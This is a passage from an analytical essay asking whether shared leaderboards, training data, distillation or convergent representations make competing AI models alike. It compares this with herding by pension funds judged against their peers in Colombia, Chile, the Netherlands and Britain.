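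Overall performance converged more clearly. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's gap over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61%, and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4 times. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes.

Customers spread their usage more evenly across developers during much of the same period. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, publishes how much text each model handles. Raman and colleagues used these figures to calculate an effective number of developers, which would be five if five companies had equal shares and close to one if a single company had nearly everything. This number grew 2.7 times from January 2025 to August 2026. They see the growth as a hopeful sign that competition is giving users more choice. That could be true, but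 customers would also spread out if the models had become interchangeable and they were choosing on price.

### Are developers responding to their rivals?

Ten of the 12 developers studied tended to improve most in the categories where they trailed. A natural explanation is that they respond when they see a rival ahead of them on the leaderboard.

A further calculation in the paper's appendix counts against this explanation. A gap can be large because the developer's old model was weak or because the best rival was strong, and the researchers estimated the two effects separately. A weaker old model predicted more improvement, but the estimate for a stronger rival was −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116, which is indistinguishable from zero. If developers were mainly chasing whoever led each category, a stronger rival should also have predicted more improvement. The result fits better with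 developers fixing their own weak points, where gains are easier, though 12 developers are too few to settle the matter.

In another check, Raman and colleagues allowed for how much each new model improved overall. Every 10 points by which a gap exceeded the developer's usual gap then went with 9.5 points of extra improvement, up from 4.8. A category that had slipped therefore seems to have recovered almost completely with the next model, as one would expect if developers had lasting profiles and kept returning to them.

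Competition and model development change together, so the ratings can't show what caused these patterns. The eight categories also overlap, since a single request can be hard, in English and about coding, and this makes profiles look more alike than they might on separate tests. All the ratings come from votes, so they measure which answers people prefer, not whether models make the same errors. Different ratings may not mean noticeably different results for users.

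The theory's results about specialisation apply only where an equilibrium exists. The theory assumes that developers care about their win rate, so every small gain brings some reward. A developer that cares only about rank gains nothing until it overtakes a rival, and then gains a lot at once. Chen and colleagues showed that such rewards can leave no stable outcome. The theory also has no equilibrium when evaluators distinguish very sharply between AI models, because whichever developer is behind wants to leap ahead and no set of investments lasts.

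### When being different pays

In the argument so far, a developer specialises only because some skills are cheaper for it to improve. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, adds that a product can also be worth more when it is unlike the others. The paper models people who use AI tools to make things such as advertisements, stories or images, and who lose out when someone else makes the same thing.

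Suppose two people each choose between two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2, and share the value if they choose the same kind. If both choose the better kind, they get 1.5 each, and either could get 2 by switching. At equilibrium, each chooses the better kind with probability 4/5, but total value would be highest if that probability were 3/5. Competition makes people's choices more varied, though less varied than would maximize total value. Raghavan proves that both statements hold generally in the model, and that variety grows with the number of competitors.

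Competition can change which AI tool people want. Raghavan had six small language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Players who gave the same answer shared the point. With a single player, Meta's Llama 3.1 was the best model, giving a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. With more players, the order reversed. Llama's first answer was usually good, but many of the extra answers it gave at more varied settings were wrong. Phi had a wider range of correct answers. When simulated players could choose between the two, most chose Llama if there was little competition and Phi if there was a lot.

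Llama would have ranked first on a test that scores each answer separately. Raghavan concludes that a developer doesn't have to build the tool that is best for most people, and may do better by filling a gap that existing tools leave. For instance, a distinctive visual style can win customers even if most users prefer another. By the same logic, training data is worth more to a developer if its rivals don't have it.

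These rewards come from the market, and a leaderboard may not reflect them. Suppose 60% of voters prefer either of two nearly identical chatbots, and the other 40% prefer a distinctive one. In head-to-head votes like Arena's, each of the similar chatbots beats the distinctive one by 60 to 40. If voters chose among all three at once, the similar chatbots would get 30% each and the distinctive one would come first with 40%. Raghavan suggests trying such votes. A later paper by Kate Donahue and Raghavan, *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about ordinary leaderboards. As Raman and colleagues summarise it, competing on the standard win rate can encourage sameness, while weighting wins differently can encourage specialisation.

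Raghavan's argument also applies only where similar output loses value, as in marketing or art. Someone who wants a bug fixed or a tax form checked doesn't mind if other people get the same correct answer. Much of what AI companies now sell is work of this kind, so the pressure to be different may be weakest in the coding and office tasks where they compete hardest.

### A wide spread on freelance work

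The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. The index is not among the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

On Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the newest model completes 41.3% of the freelance projects and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes 20.8%. This twofold gap isn't strong evidence that rival companies build different models, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gets 21.3% and its Fable 5.1 gets 17.9%, a spread within one company as wide as the spread between companies. One new model is well ahead, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic specialises in freelance work.

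Comparing Opus with Astra is more useful, because they are close in overall performance.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus minus Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 | +0.5 |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 | −3.2 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 | +7.7 |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4 | 64.4 | 71.0 | −6.6 |
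| Hard exam questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 74.2 | 67.7 | 57.2 | +10.5 |

The half-point difference on the Remote Labor Index is about one project, but the same two models are 7 to 10 points apart on three of the other tests, and the same model does not always lead. This is a better example of what the view predicts, because the two rivals have reached similar overall scores with different strengths. However, the comparison covers only two models at one moment, and their successors may differ in other ways.

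Test conditions can also produce part of the gap between models' scores. In an earlier round of the Remote Labor Index in July, Fable 5 scored 16.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, but 新智元 notes that Fable had a budget of up to $150 per project and the other models had $50.

### A developer that gave up points

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is an example of a company choosing a lower score. Its Kimi K3 model, announced in July 2026, scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but lagged in mathematics and hacking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The British and American government institutes that test AI models jointly found that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. Again, models with similar headline scores had different strengths. This could support either view, though, because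 a developer that builds to popular tests would also match its rivals on those tests and fall behind elsewhere.

In October, Moonshot could have closed much of the gap in hacking but chose to close less of it. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. A rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%, more than the released version but less than the unreleased one.

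Moonshot's reason was safety, since anyone can download the model and nobody can recall it afterwards. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company did not want to extend what openly available models can do in cyberattacks, and it tried to preserve general programming skill. It seems to have preserved that skill, because K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, within a point of Opus 5.5.

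A developer can evidently have goals that matter more to it than a test score. But the hacking test was Moonshot's own, and none of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index measures hacking, so the decision did little or nothing to lower the company's place in the public rankings. K3.1 Pro did almost as well as Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, which does count toward the index.

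## The view that models are alike for other reasons

Models could be alike even without shared evaluations. Developers use much of the same training text and similar designs, and they sometimes train their models on the outputs of one another's models. Their models also have to describe the same world, and there may be few good ways to do that. If these causes explain most of the similarity, changing the evaluations would do little to reduce it.

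### The component-sharing hypothesis

An early version of this argument was about automated decisions that affect people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that organisations' systems will tend to fail the same people if they are built from the same components, such as training data or a base model. The paper's main example was a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects.

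The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if failures were independent. Suppose three employers' systems each wrongly reject 20% of applicants. If the failures were independent, all three would wrongly reject 0.8% of applicants. If all three in fact wrongly reject 4%, the measure is 5. This baseline ignores the fact that some cases are harder than others, but that matters less when one compares sharing with not sharing on the same data.

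On three datasets from fairness research, sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that others adapt for their own purposes, had mixed effects. Failures were more alike when developers trained only a thin layer on top of the shared model than when they adjusted the whole model.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups and colleagues extended the question to systems already in use. Someone whom one system fails can try another, unless they all fail that person. The researchers expected such failures across all systems to become more common as organisations shared more components.

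*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) then tested the hypothesis on more than 350 language models. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But so did more accurate models, even those with different architectures from different companies. The components that outsiders can see therefore explain only part of the similarity.

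### The same text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Two developers who had never looked at a leaderboard would still train their models on the same encyclopedia articles and forum threads, and the popular misconceptions they contain.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers gave openly available models 250 unfinished prompts, mostly factual, and recorded the 20 tokens that each model rated most likely to come next. They scored the similarity of two models' lists by dividing the number of tokens on both by the number on at least one, so two lists with 10 tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. They then subtracted the overlap between lists for unrelated prompts, because some common words appear whatever the prompt.

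The most useful comparisons involve the Pile, a public collection of text on which several groups have trained models, including the Pythia family.

| Pair | Main difference | Adjusted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia models | Size | 0.43 |
| Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B | Project | 0.43 |
| Pythia and RWKV-4-Pile | Basic design | 0.43 |
| Pythia and Cerebras-GPT | Organisation, training recipe, way of splitting text into tokens | 0.35 |
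| Models with no documented relationship | Nearly everything | 0.15 |

The similarity also appeared early in training. Two Pythia models already had a similarity of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when a correct answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. Learning the right answers therefore can't explain the similarity, and nobody had yet trained the models for any test.

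This is good evidence that shared data alone can make models alike, but identical data is an extreme case. The unrelated models in the last row probably also shared a lot of web text, and they were much less alike. Leading developers also add private data and do far more post-training than the makers of these older models did.

Something similar may happen with current models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports 12,000 answers about 300 writing systems from the models of four competing developers. The models tended to overstate and understate the same features, which the paper attributes to their common training material. That is plausible, but the other causes are hard to rule out because the companies keep their data secret.

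### The same designs and methods

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. This shared design can lead to similar faults. For instance, most models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes it harder for them to count the letters in a word.

Still, architecture seems to matter less than data. RWKV is not a transformer, but in Wu and colleagues' comparison it was as close to Pythia as another transformer was. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions during training with simple statistics, such as how often short sequences of words occur. It reports that models go through the same phases whatever their architecture, data or size. They all share the task of predicting the next word. A developer that changed only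 the architecture might therefore add little variety.

### Training on other models' outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers do it because it is cheaper than working everything out themselves. It can also happen by accident when they train on text from the web, which now contains a lot of AI writing.

*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in 18 models from eight companies. The models used software tools to handle customer-service requests, such as cancelling a flight. Some steps are unavoidable, so the researchers concentrated on optional ones, such as looking up a booking again before cancelling it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 made the same optional choices as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 82.6% of cases, compared with 81.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1.

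Yang and colleagues suggest that Kimi inherited habits from Claude, though similarity alone can't establish that. The similarity also depended on whether the models succeeded. On tasks that both models completed, Kimi agreed with Claude on 66% of optional choices and with GPT-5 on 14%. On tasks that both failed, it agreed with Claude on 36% and with GPT-5 on 39%.

To test distillation with a known teacher, the researchers also trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude doing these tasks. Its similarity to Claude in tool use rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek's R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Distillation therefore makes a student more like its teacher without making it more like models in general. It would make models alike across the industry only if most developers distilled from the same few teachers.

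### Common suppliers and staff

Developers also pay people to write examples and to choose between a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers people prefer. Firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI have sold this work to several competing developers. If the same raters apply the same instructions, they will push different models in the same direction.

The answers that raters choose between can limit what they teach a model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers that expressed different values. Someone grieving, for example, might prefer a religious answer or a secular one. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression,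 a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, so a rater who wanted such an answer would rarely have had one to choose. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, which shows that the models could write such answers but rarely did by default. The study doesn't trace where developers bought their data, so shared data suppliers are only one possible reason for the similar defaults.

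Staff who change companies may also spread methods. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers often move between the large companies. Even if they take no documents, they bring a sense of which experiments are worth running. There is little direct evidence of how much this affects the finished models.

### Do better models converge on the same picture of the world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a deeper reason why models are alike. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. The hypothesis is that the representations in different networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained on different data or different kinds of data, such as text and images.

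The paper suggests three reasons why models are alike. The more tasks a model must do, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which rules out many unusual ones.

A mathematical argument makes this more precise. Some learning methods in effect estimate log[P(a given b) / P(a)], which measures how much more often *a* occurs with *b* than it does overall. If snow appears in 2% of scenes but in 20% of scenes with skis, the value is log 10. In an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one description, this number is the same for pictures and text, so image and text models trained this way learn the same structure. Real descriptions leave things out, though, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that some ideas, such as a belief in free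 speech, are hard to photograph.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. It also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, it found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted the matches. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

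*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these measurements can make larger models look more alike by chance. Some measures rise when models represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and models with more layers offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of images and captions and repeating the whole procedure. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still agreed about which items were near neighbours.

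Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the collection grew to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of text and image models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Recent language models also no longer fitted the original trend on reasoning benchmarks.

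The dispute continues. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend does hold for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that noise in the data lowers measured agreement. But Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, attribute the gap to differences between what pictures and captions contain, which larger models would not remove.

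Most of this argument is about text and images, though, while the models on a leaderboard are all language models. The evidence that language models are alike is much stronger. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models arranged descriptions of images within the same category and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families.

That result can't show whether the models are alike because they fit the same world or because they learned from the same text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that similar internal structures are not enough to show that models are converging on reality. Huh and colleagues mention other explanations, including researchers' shared preference for human-like AI and the influence of available hardware on which designs succeed.

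The hypothesis also explains shared right answers better than shared wrong ones. If models were converging on an accurate picture of the world, their errors should become rarer, but there is no obvious reason why the remaining errors should match. When two models give the same wrong answer, it seems more likely that both learned from the same misleading source or that the question makes one particular mistake easy to make.

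### Why the causes are hard to separate

People who blame shared tests for the similarity can reply that developers often choose the same inputs because of those tests. Developers commonly decide how to filter web text by training small models on different versions and comparing their benchmark scores. A developer that wants to distil coding skill will probably choose a teacher model near the top of a coding leaderboard. In Raman and colleagues' model, a shared test can also align developers whose technologies differ.

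This makes the causes hard to separate statistically. Suppose a new benchmark leads ten developers to buy the same practice tasks, and their models become more alike. Researchers who compared only models with the same amount of shared data would find that the benchmark had no effect, because the benchmark made the models more alike by increasing the data they shared. But if the researchers didn't account for shared data at all, they could attribute similarity to the benchmark that would have arisen anyway.

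The reply explains some of the evidence less well. The Pythia models were alike before they could do well on any test. No major leaderboard ranks models by how traditional their advice is, although Arena's voters might reward some values indirectly.

### What each view predicts when a test changes

The views differ more clearly in what they predict after someone changes a test.

| Change | Shared tests make developers alike | Rivals stay different | Models are alike for other reasons |
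|---|---|---|---|
| A popular new test appears | Models become more alike on the skill it covers, once developers have had time to respond | Scores rise, but each developer keeps its own strengths | Likeness continues on its existing trend |
| A test is retired | Models slowly drift apart on that skill | Developers return to what they improve most cheaply | Little changes |
| Coding gets twice the weight | All developers shift towards coding | Those that can improve coding cheaply shift most, so gaps may widen | Little changes unless developers also change their inputs |

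The third view also predicts that models will become more alike when developers adopt the same data source or teacher model, including on skills that no test covers. Researchers would therefore need to track both tested and untested skills to compare the views.

The timing of a test's introduction or retirement can mislead on its own, because people often write a test when developers are already starting to work on a skill, and retire it because all the top models do well. A change in the weights given to tests would be more informative if it had nothing to do with developers' plans. Even then, the effects might take months to appear, because developers would have trained some of the next models before the change.

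### Where the three views part

- Whether a pass mark causes herding. The first view expects managers or developers who fear failing to move towards the benchmark or one another. The second expects them to pass in different ways, and the third expects any likeness to have begun before the test.
- Whether models' errors really are alike. Similar internal structures don't settle this, any more than similar scores do. The second view would be in trouble if rivals' errors matched closely even after allowing for difficulty. The other two would then still have to explain why.
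- Whether finance is a fair guide to AI. A fund manager can copy a rival's portfolio by buying the same shares, but a developer can't copy a rival's model so easily. Managers may also hold similar portfolios because they have the same information, which is the third view's explanation applied to finance.
- How costly joint failure would be. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall even if nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is the most accurate choice for each of them alone. On the other side, Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that job applicants may gain on average, because about as many people get hired and those with offers have more employers to choose from.

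## Pension funds judged against each other: Colombia and Chile

In June 2007, Colombia's government loosened a rule that penalised pension companies for earning much less than their competitors. The companies' trade association had monthly records of each company's holdings from before and after the change. In those records, the companies moved toward one another less under the looser rule. This is the best evidence so far that judging companies against their peers can cause herding.

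### A minimum return that depended on competitors

Workers in Colombia's private pension system chose one of six companies and left the investing to it. Each company ran a single fund, so all its customers held the same mix of assets, whatever their age. By June 2010 the six funds held $44 billion, about a third of it in Colombian shares.

The minimum return guarantee compared each fund's average annual return over three years with the average for all six. If a fund fell below the minimum, the company had to make up the difference from its own capital. Pension companies are small relative to the savings they manage. *Asset Price Effects of Peer Benchmarking* (Acharya and Pedraza, 2015) calculates that missing the minimum by half a percentage point would have used up a typical company's entire net worth.

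Until June 2007, the minimum was 70% of the average return. After that, it was the lower of 70% of the average and the average minus 2.6 percentage points. In the three years to the end of 2009, the funds earned an average of 6.01% a year, so the minimum was 3.41%. Under the old formula, it would have been about 4.2%. The other two rows below use invented averages.

| Average return of the six funds | Minimum under the old rule | Minimum under the new rule | Permitted gap, old rule | Permitted gap, new rule |
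|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 6.01% | 4.21% | 3.41% | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 2% | 1.4% | −0.6% | 0.6 points | 2.6 points |

The two formulas give the same minimum when the average is about 8.67%, because 30% of 8.67 is 2.6. The reform therefore made no difference when returns were higher than that, and the most difference when they were poor. When the average was negative, the old formula, taken literally, put the minimum above the average, so at least one fund had to miss it.

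A company could keep its returns from falling further behind the average by holding the same investments as the other companies. The guarantee did not reward companies for beating the average, although good returns might still attract customers.

### What the companies bought

Acharya and Pedraza followed the six funds' holdings from January 2004 to December 2010. For each Colombian share, they took its weight in a fund and subtracted its weight in the six funds' combined portfolio. If a fund had 2% of its money in a company and the combined portfolio had 5%, the difference was −3 percentage points. A manager who wants to be more like the others will buy shares with a negative difference. The researchers therefore looked at the correlation between this difference and the fund's purchases the following month.

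Before the reform, the correlation averaged −14.0%, so managers tended to buy assets they held less of than their competitors did. After the reform, it averaged 2.5%, and this tendency disappeared. Under the stricter rule, the funds whose three-year returns trailed the others' also moved most toward the other funds' portfolios. This would be expected if managers feared the penalty, because those funds were closest to incurring it.

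Pedraza (2014) found in *Strategic interactions and portfolio choice in money management* that underperforming funds made their portfolios more like their competitors' by buying shares they lacked rather than selling those they held in excess. This was probably because workers were paying in more than pensioners took out, so managers could adjust their portfolios with new money.

But a correlation of −14% is weak. Squaring it shows that the gap with competitors accounts for about 2% of the variation in what managers bought each month. The correlation also describes the direction of trades, not the resulting portfolios. Acharya and Pedraza don't report how far apart the six portfolios were before and after the reform, so the herding may have made them only slightly more alike.

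The effect could still build up, because each manager's best portfolio depends on what the others choose. Pedraza (2015), in *Strategic Interactions and Portfolio Choice in Money Management*, models managers who take one another's responses into account and finds that this strengthens herding. In the model, the manager least restricted by the penalty drives what everyone holds, and which manager that is can depend on who has earned good returns. A test that compares competitors with each other may therefore lead them to become more like whoever has done best lately, even if that success was partly luck.

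No fund fell below the minimum between 1996 and 2010. In the years the researchers studied, the closest any fund came was in October 2008, during the global financial crisis, when the weakest fund was still 1.18 points above it. The penalty may still have mattered, since managers who stay close together to avoid failing will rarely fail. But the evidence only covers how companies respond to the threat of a penalty, because no company had to pay one.

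### What happened to share prices

If several large funds buy the same shares to match one another, they may push up prices for no good reason. This is hard to measure because managers also buy shares when they learn something good about a company, and then the price would rise anyway. Acharya and Pedraza therefore first estimated how much of the funds' buying they could predict from the strictness of the guarantee, the funds' relative returns and their gaps with competitors. They then compared only this predicted part with each share's abnormal return, its return beyond what one would expect from the Colombian market as a whole.

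For the average share, an increase of one standard deviation in this kind of buying raised that month's abnormal return by 3.53%. The gain disappeared within two quarters, which suggests that the buying did not reflect anything lasting about the companies. The effect was greatest for shares that few people traded. A version of the calculation that split shares into two groups put it at about 10.5% for hard-to-trade shares and 1.5% for the rest.

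Shares that the funds bought for this reason also began to move more closely with the other shares in the funds' combined portfolio. The correlation of their daily returns rose by 0.37 over six months, compared with an average correlation of 0.46. *Natural Experiment Sheds Light on the Market Effects of Herding* (2015), the two researchers' summary on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, calls this increase sizable. It leaves open whether the guarantee did more good than harm, because the guarantee may also have discouraged managers from taking unnecessary risks with people's pensions.

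These price estimates are less certain than the finding about trades. The 3.53% estimate has a standard error of 1.63 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 6.7%. It also did badly on a standard check of whether the factors used to predict the funds' buying give consistent answers. If all the factors were valid, a result this poor would occur only about 3% of the time, so one of them may be related to prices in some way other than through the funds' buying. The version with two groups of shares passed the check.

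The simple averages also do little to support the argument. If matching competitors makes shares move together, and the reform reduced that matching, shares should have moved together less afterwards. In the paper's summary table, the average six-month correlation was 0.33 before the reform and 0.32 after it. The financial crisis may have hidden a larger fall, since most shares drop together in a crisis, but the case for an effect on comovement then depends on the statistical model.

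Acharya and Pedraza issued their paper as preliminary work. The journal version, *Asset price effects of peer benchmarking* (Pedraza and Pulga, 2019), keeps the main conclusions that buying to match competitors raised returns for a short time, that the gains reversed in the next quarter, and that shares moved together more than the companies' circumstances could explain.

### Could something else explain the change?

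All six companies came under the new rule at the same time, so none remained under the old rule for comparison. The data include more than 2,000 monthly observations of shares, but these all come from six managers and one reform. Anything else that changed around the middle of 2007 could have affected the results.

Other things changed around the time of the reform. The financial crisis began soon afterwards. The funds also grew quickly, and the proportion of their money in Colombian shares rose from 13% in 2006 to 32% in 2010. Managers buying that many shares may have paid less attention to small differences from their competitors. The timing is also a problem. If the three-year average return was above 8.67% when the reform took effect, the minimum stayed the same at first, and managers must have been responding to the prospect of worse years.

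The crisis is not a very convincing explanation, though. Frightened managers would seem more likely to stick together, and the Colombian managers did the opposite. *Herd Behaviour of Pension Funds by Asset Class* (Koetsier and Bikker, 2023) found that Dutch pension funds herded in shares about as much during the crisis of 2007 to 2009 as in calmer years, and herded more in buying shares during the dot-com crash. An alternative explanation would also need to account for the laggards. Rapid growth might weaken every manager's interest in matching competitors, but it is less clear why the managers closest to the penalty were the keenest to match them beforehand.

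The reform therefore probably reduced herding, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. A second reform in another country, or a group of exempt managers, would have made the estimate far more reliable.

### Chile's guarantee

Chile replaced its state pension system with privately managed individual accounts in 1981. Managers there also had to guarantee a return within 2 percentage points of the industry average, according to *Product Choice Under Government Regulation*. They had to keep reserves to back the guarantee. Bravo and Ruiz (2015), in *Herding Behavior and Default in Funded Pension Schemes*, argue that this requirement causes herding. They simulated managers who departed from the usual investment strategy and found that the reserves were larger than necessary. If so, Chilean managers could have used more varied strategies without putting the guarantee at risk.

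*Deconstructing Herding* (Raddatz and Schmukler, 2013), the most detailed study of their behaviour, examined monthly portfolios from 1996 to 2005. Managers herded more in assets that were riskier or that the market had less information about, such as corporate bonds compared with government bonds. Herding was also more common among close competitors, meaning funds of the same type run by different companies, and much less common among funds run by the same company.

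Herding was most common among close competitors, which customers and regulators would compare with one another, and less common among funds within one company. Funds within one company share analysts and information, so one might expect plenty of herding among them if it came only from having the same information. However, a company may deliberately give its funds different jobs, such as a cautious one for older workers and a riskier one for the young, which would also make their trades differ.

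The greater herding in poorly understood assets may have a different cause. A manager who knows little about a bond may take a competitor's purchase as a sign that it is worth having. In *Deconstructing herding*, an earlier version of the study, Raddatz and Schmukler (2011) suggested that funds copied one another to extract information and improve returns, as well as to reduce risk. A manager could copy others for information even without a performance test.

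Olivares and Sepúlveda (2007), in *How do fund managers invest*, studied 1997–2001 and 2002–2005 and attributed more of the similarity among managers to the guarantee. They separated managers' tendency to repeat their own trades from their tendency to follow others', and found that following others explained most of the correlation among their strategies. This is good evidence that Chilean managers followed one another, but it doesn't show why, because the method can't distinguish fear of the penalty from a wish to learn from competitors.

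Raddatz and Schmukler are more cautious about the cause, writing that herding "might be also driven by market forces and partly by regulation." Koetsier and Bikker later summarised the study as finding that regulation was the main cause, which is a stronger claim. Chile's experience fits the Colombian result, but without a comparison between stricter and looser rules, it adds little evidence that a guarantee causes herding.

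### Herding without a guarantee

Pension funds also herd in countries that have no such guarantee. The Netherlands is a useful example because its funds face almost no restrictions on what they may buy, according to *Herding behavior of Dutch pension funds in asset class investments* (Koetsier and Bikker, 2018). Dutch law requires industry-wide funds to report a risk-adjusted performance score, but the score compares each fund with benchmarks it has chosen itself.

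Koetsier and Bikker (2023) applied a common measure of herding to all Dutch pension funds from 1999 to 2014. If half of all trades in a quarter are purchases, but 60% of the funds trading corporate bonds are buying them, the difference is 10 percentage points. If chance alone would produce a difference of 3 points, the herding measure is 7%. The Dutch funds averaged 7% for buying and 8% for selling.

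The Dutch funds herded most in assets that are hard to value, much as Chilean managers did.

| Type of asset | Herding when buying | Herding when selling |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in developed countries | 7% | 4% |
| Shares in emerging economies | 15% | 16% |
| Property owned through investment funds | 2% | 6% |
| Property owned directly | 8% | 17% |

Since this pattern also appears without a guarantee, finding it in Chile is not evidence that the Chilean guarantee caused it. Dutch funds even herded more than Chilean ones in government bonds, at 7% compared with 1%. American pension funds, however, herded very little in shares. A well-known 1992 study put their average at 2.7%, although it covered only all-share portfolios and could not detect funds moving together between shares and bonds. Herding evidently varies a lot among countries for reasons other than guarantees.

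Much of what this measure counts may not be herding in the strict sense. *Pension funds' herding* (Broeders, Chen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why large Dutch funds traded in the same direction between 2009 and 2015. Many funds keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, so when share prices fall they all buy more. Funds also react in similar ways to outside events such as regulatory changes. And some funds deliberately copy other funds' strategy changes without an economic reason. Broeders and colleagues found evidence of all three, but only the last is clearly herding. The other two better fit the view that competitors are alike because they face the same circumstances.

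Trading in the same direction also doesn't necessarily make portfolios more alike. If one fund has 10% of its money in a company and another has 2%, and both raise their holding by one point, they are still 8 points apart. If the first fund instead sells 2 points and the second buys 2 points, the gap falls to 4 points, even though they traded in opposite directions. The Colombian study measured movement toward competitors' portfolios, which is closer to convergence. The Dutch figures therefore don't contradict it, and they don't show whether Dutch funds were converging.

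British funds are a more interesting comparison because they had no legal guarantee but had strong reasons to watch one another. *The market for lemmings* (Blake, Sarno and Zinna, 2017) studied monthly records from 1987 to 2012 for 189 funds that promised workers a set pension. When many funds moved into a type of asset in one month, funds tended to move into it the next month as well. The paper found that funds following other funds accounted for more than ten times as much of this pattern as funds repeating their own trades.

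For most of those years, British funds were commonly judged against the average of their peers. Trustees usually reviewed their managers' performance every quarter and could replace those who did badly. According to Cass Business School's *The market for lemmings*, David Blake thought managers herded around the average because they feared falling behind their peer group. British managers may therefore have faced a peer-relative test too, with dismissal as the penalty rather than a payment from the company's capital. Britain is still an example of herding without a legal test, but a poor example of herding without any test.

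British local authorities' pension funds appeared in published league tables, and they kept using peer averages after many private employers' funds had switched to benchmarks designed for their own needs. They followed one another nearly three times as much as they followed private employers' funds, which showed only a slight preference for following their own kind. This pattern is consistent with league tables encouraging herding, but local authorities' funds had other things in common. All were still open to new members, which gave them similar obligations, and many took advice from the same few consultants. Blake and colleagues did not know which consultant advised each fund, so they could not separate the effect of the league tables from that of the shared advice.

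## How a pass mark changes the risks a fund will take

Colombia's pass mark moved with the average of the six funds, so a company could protect itself by copying the others. A fixed pass mark, such as half a percentage point a year below a benchmark, instead gives a fund that expects to pass a reason to follow the benchmark, because taking less risk makes it more likely to pass. A fund that expects to fail needs luck, so it has a better chance of passing if it takes more risk.

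### The chance of failing

Suppose a fund fails if its return over ten years averages more than 0.5 percentage points a year below its benchmark's. If the yearly differences between the two returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent of one another, the chance of failing is

Φ( (−0.5 − α) / (σ/√10) )

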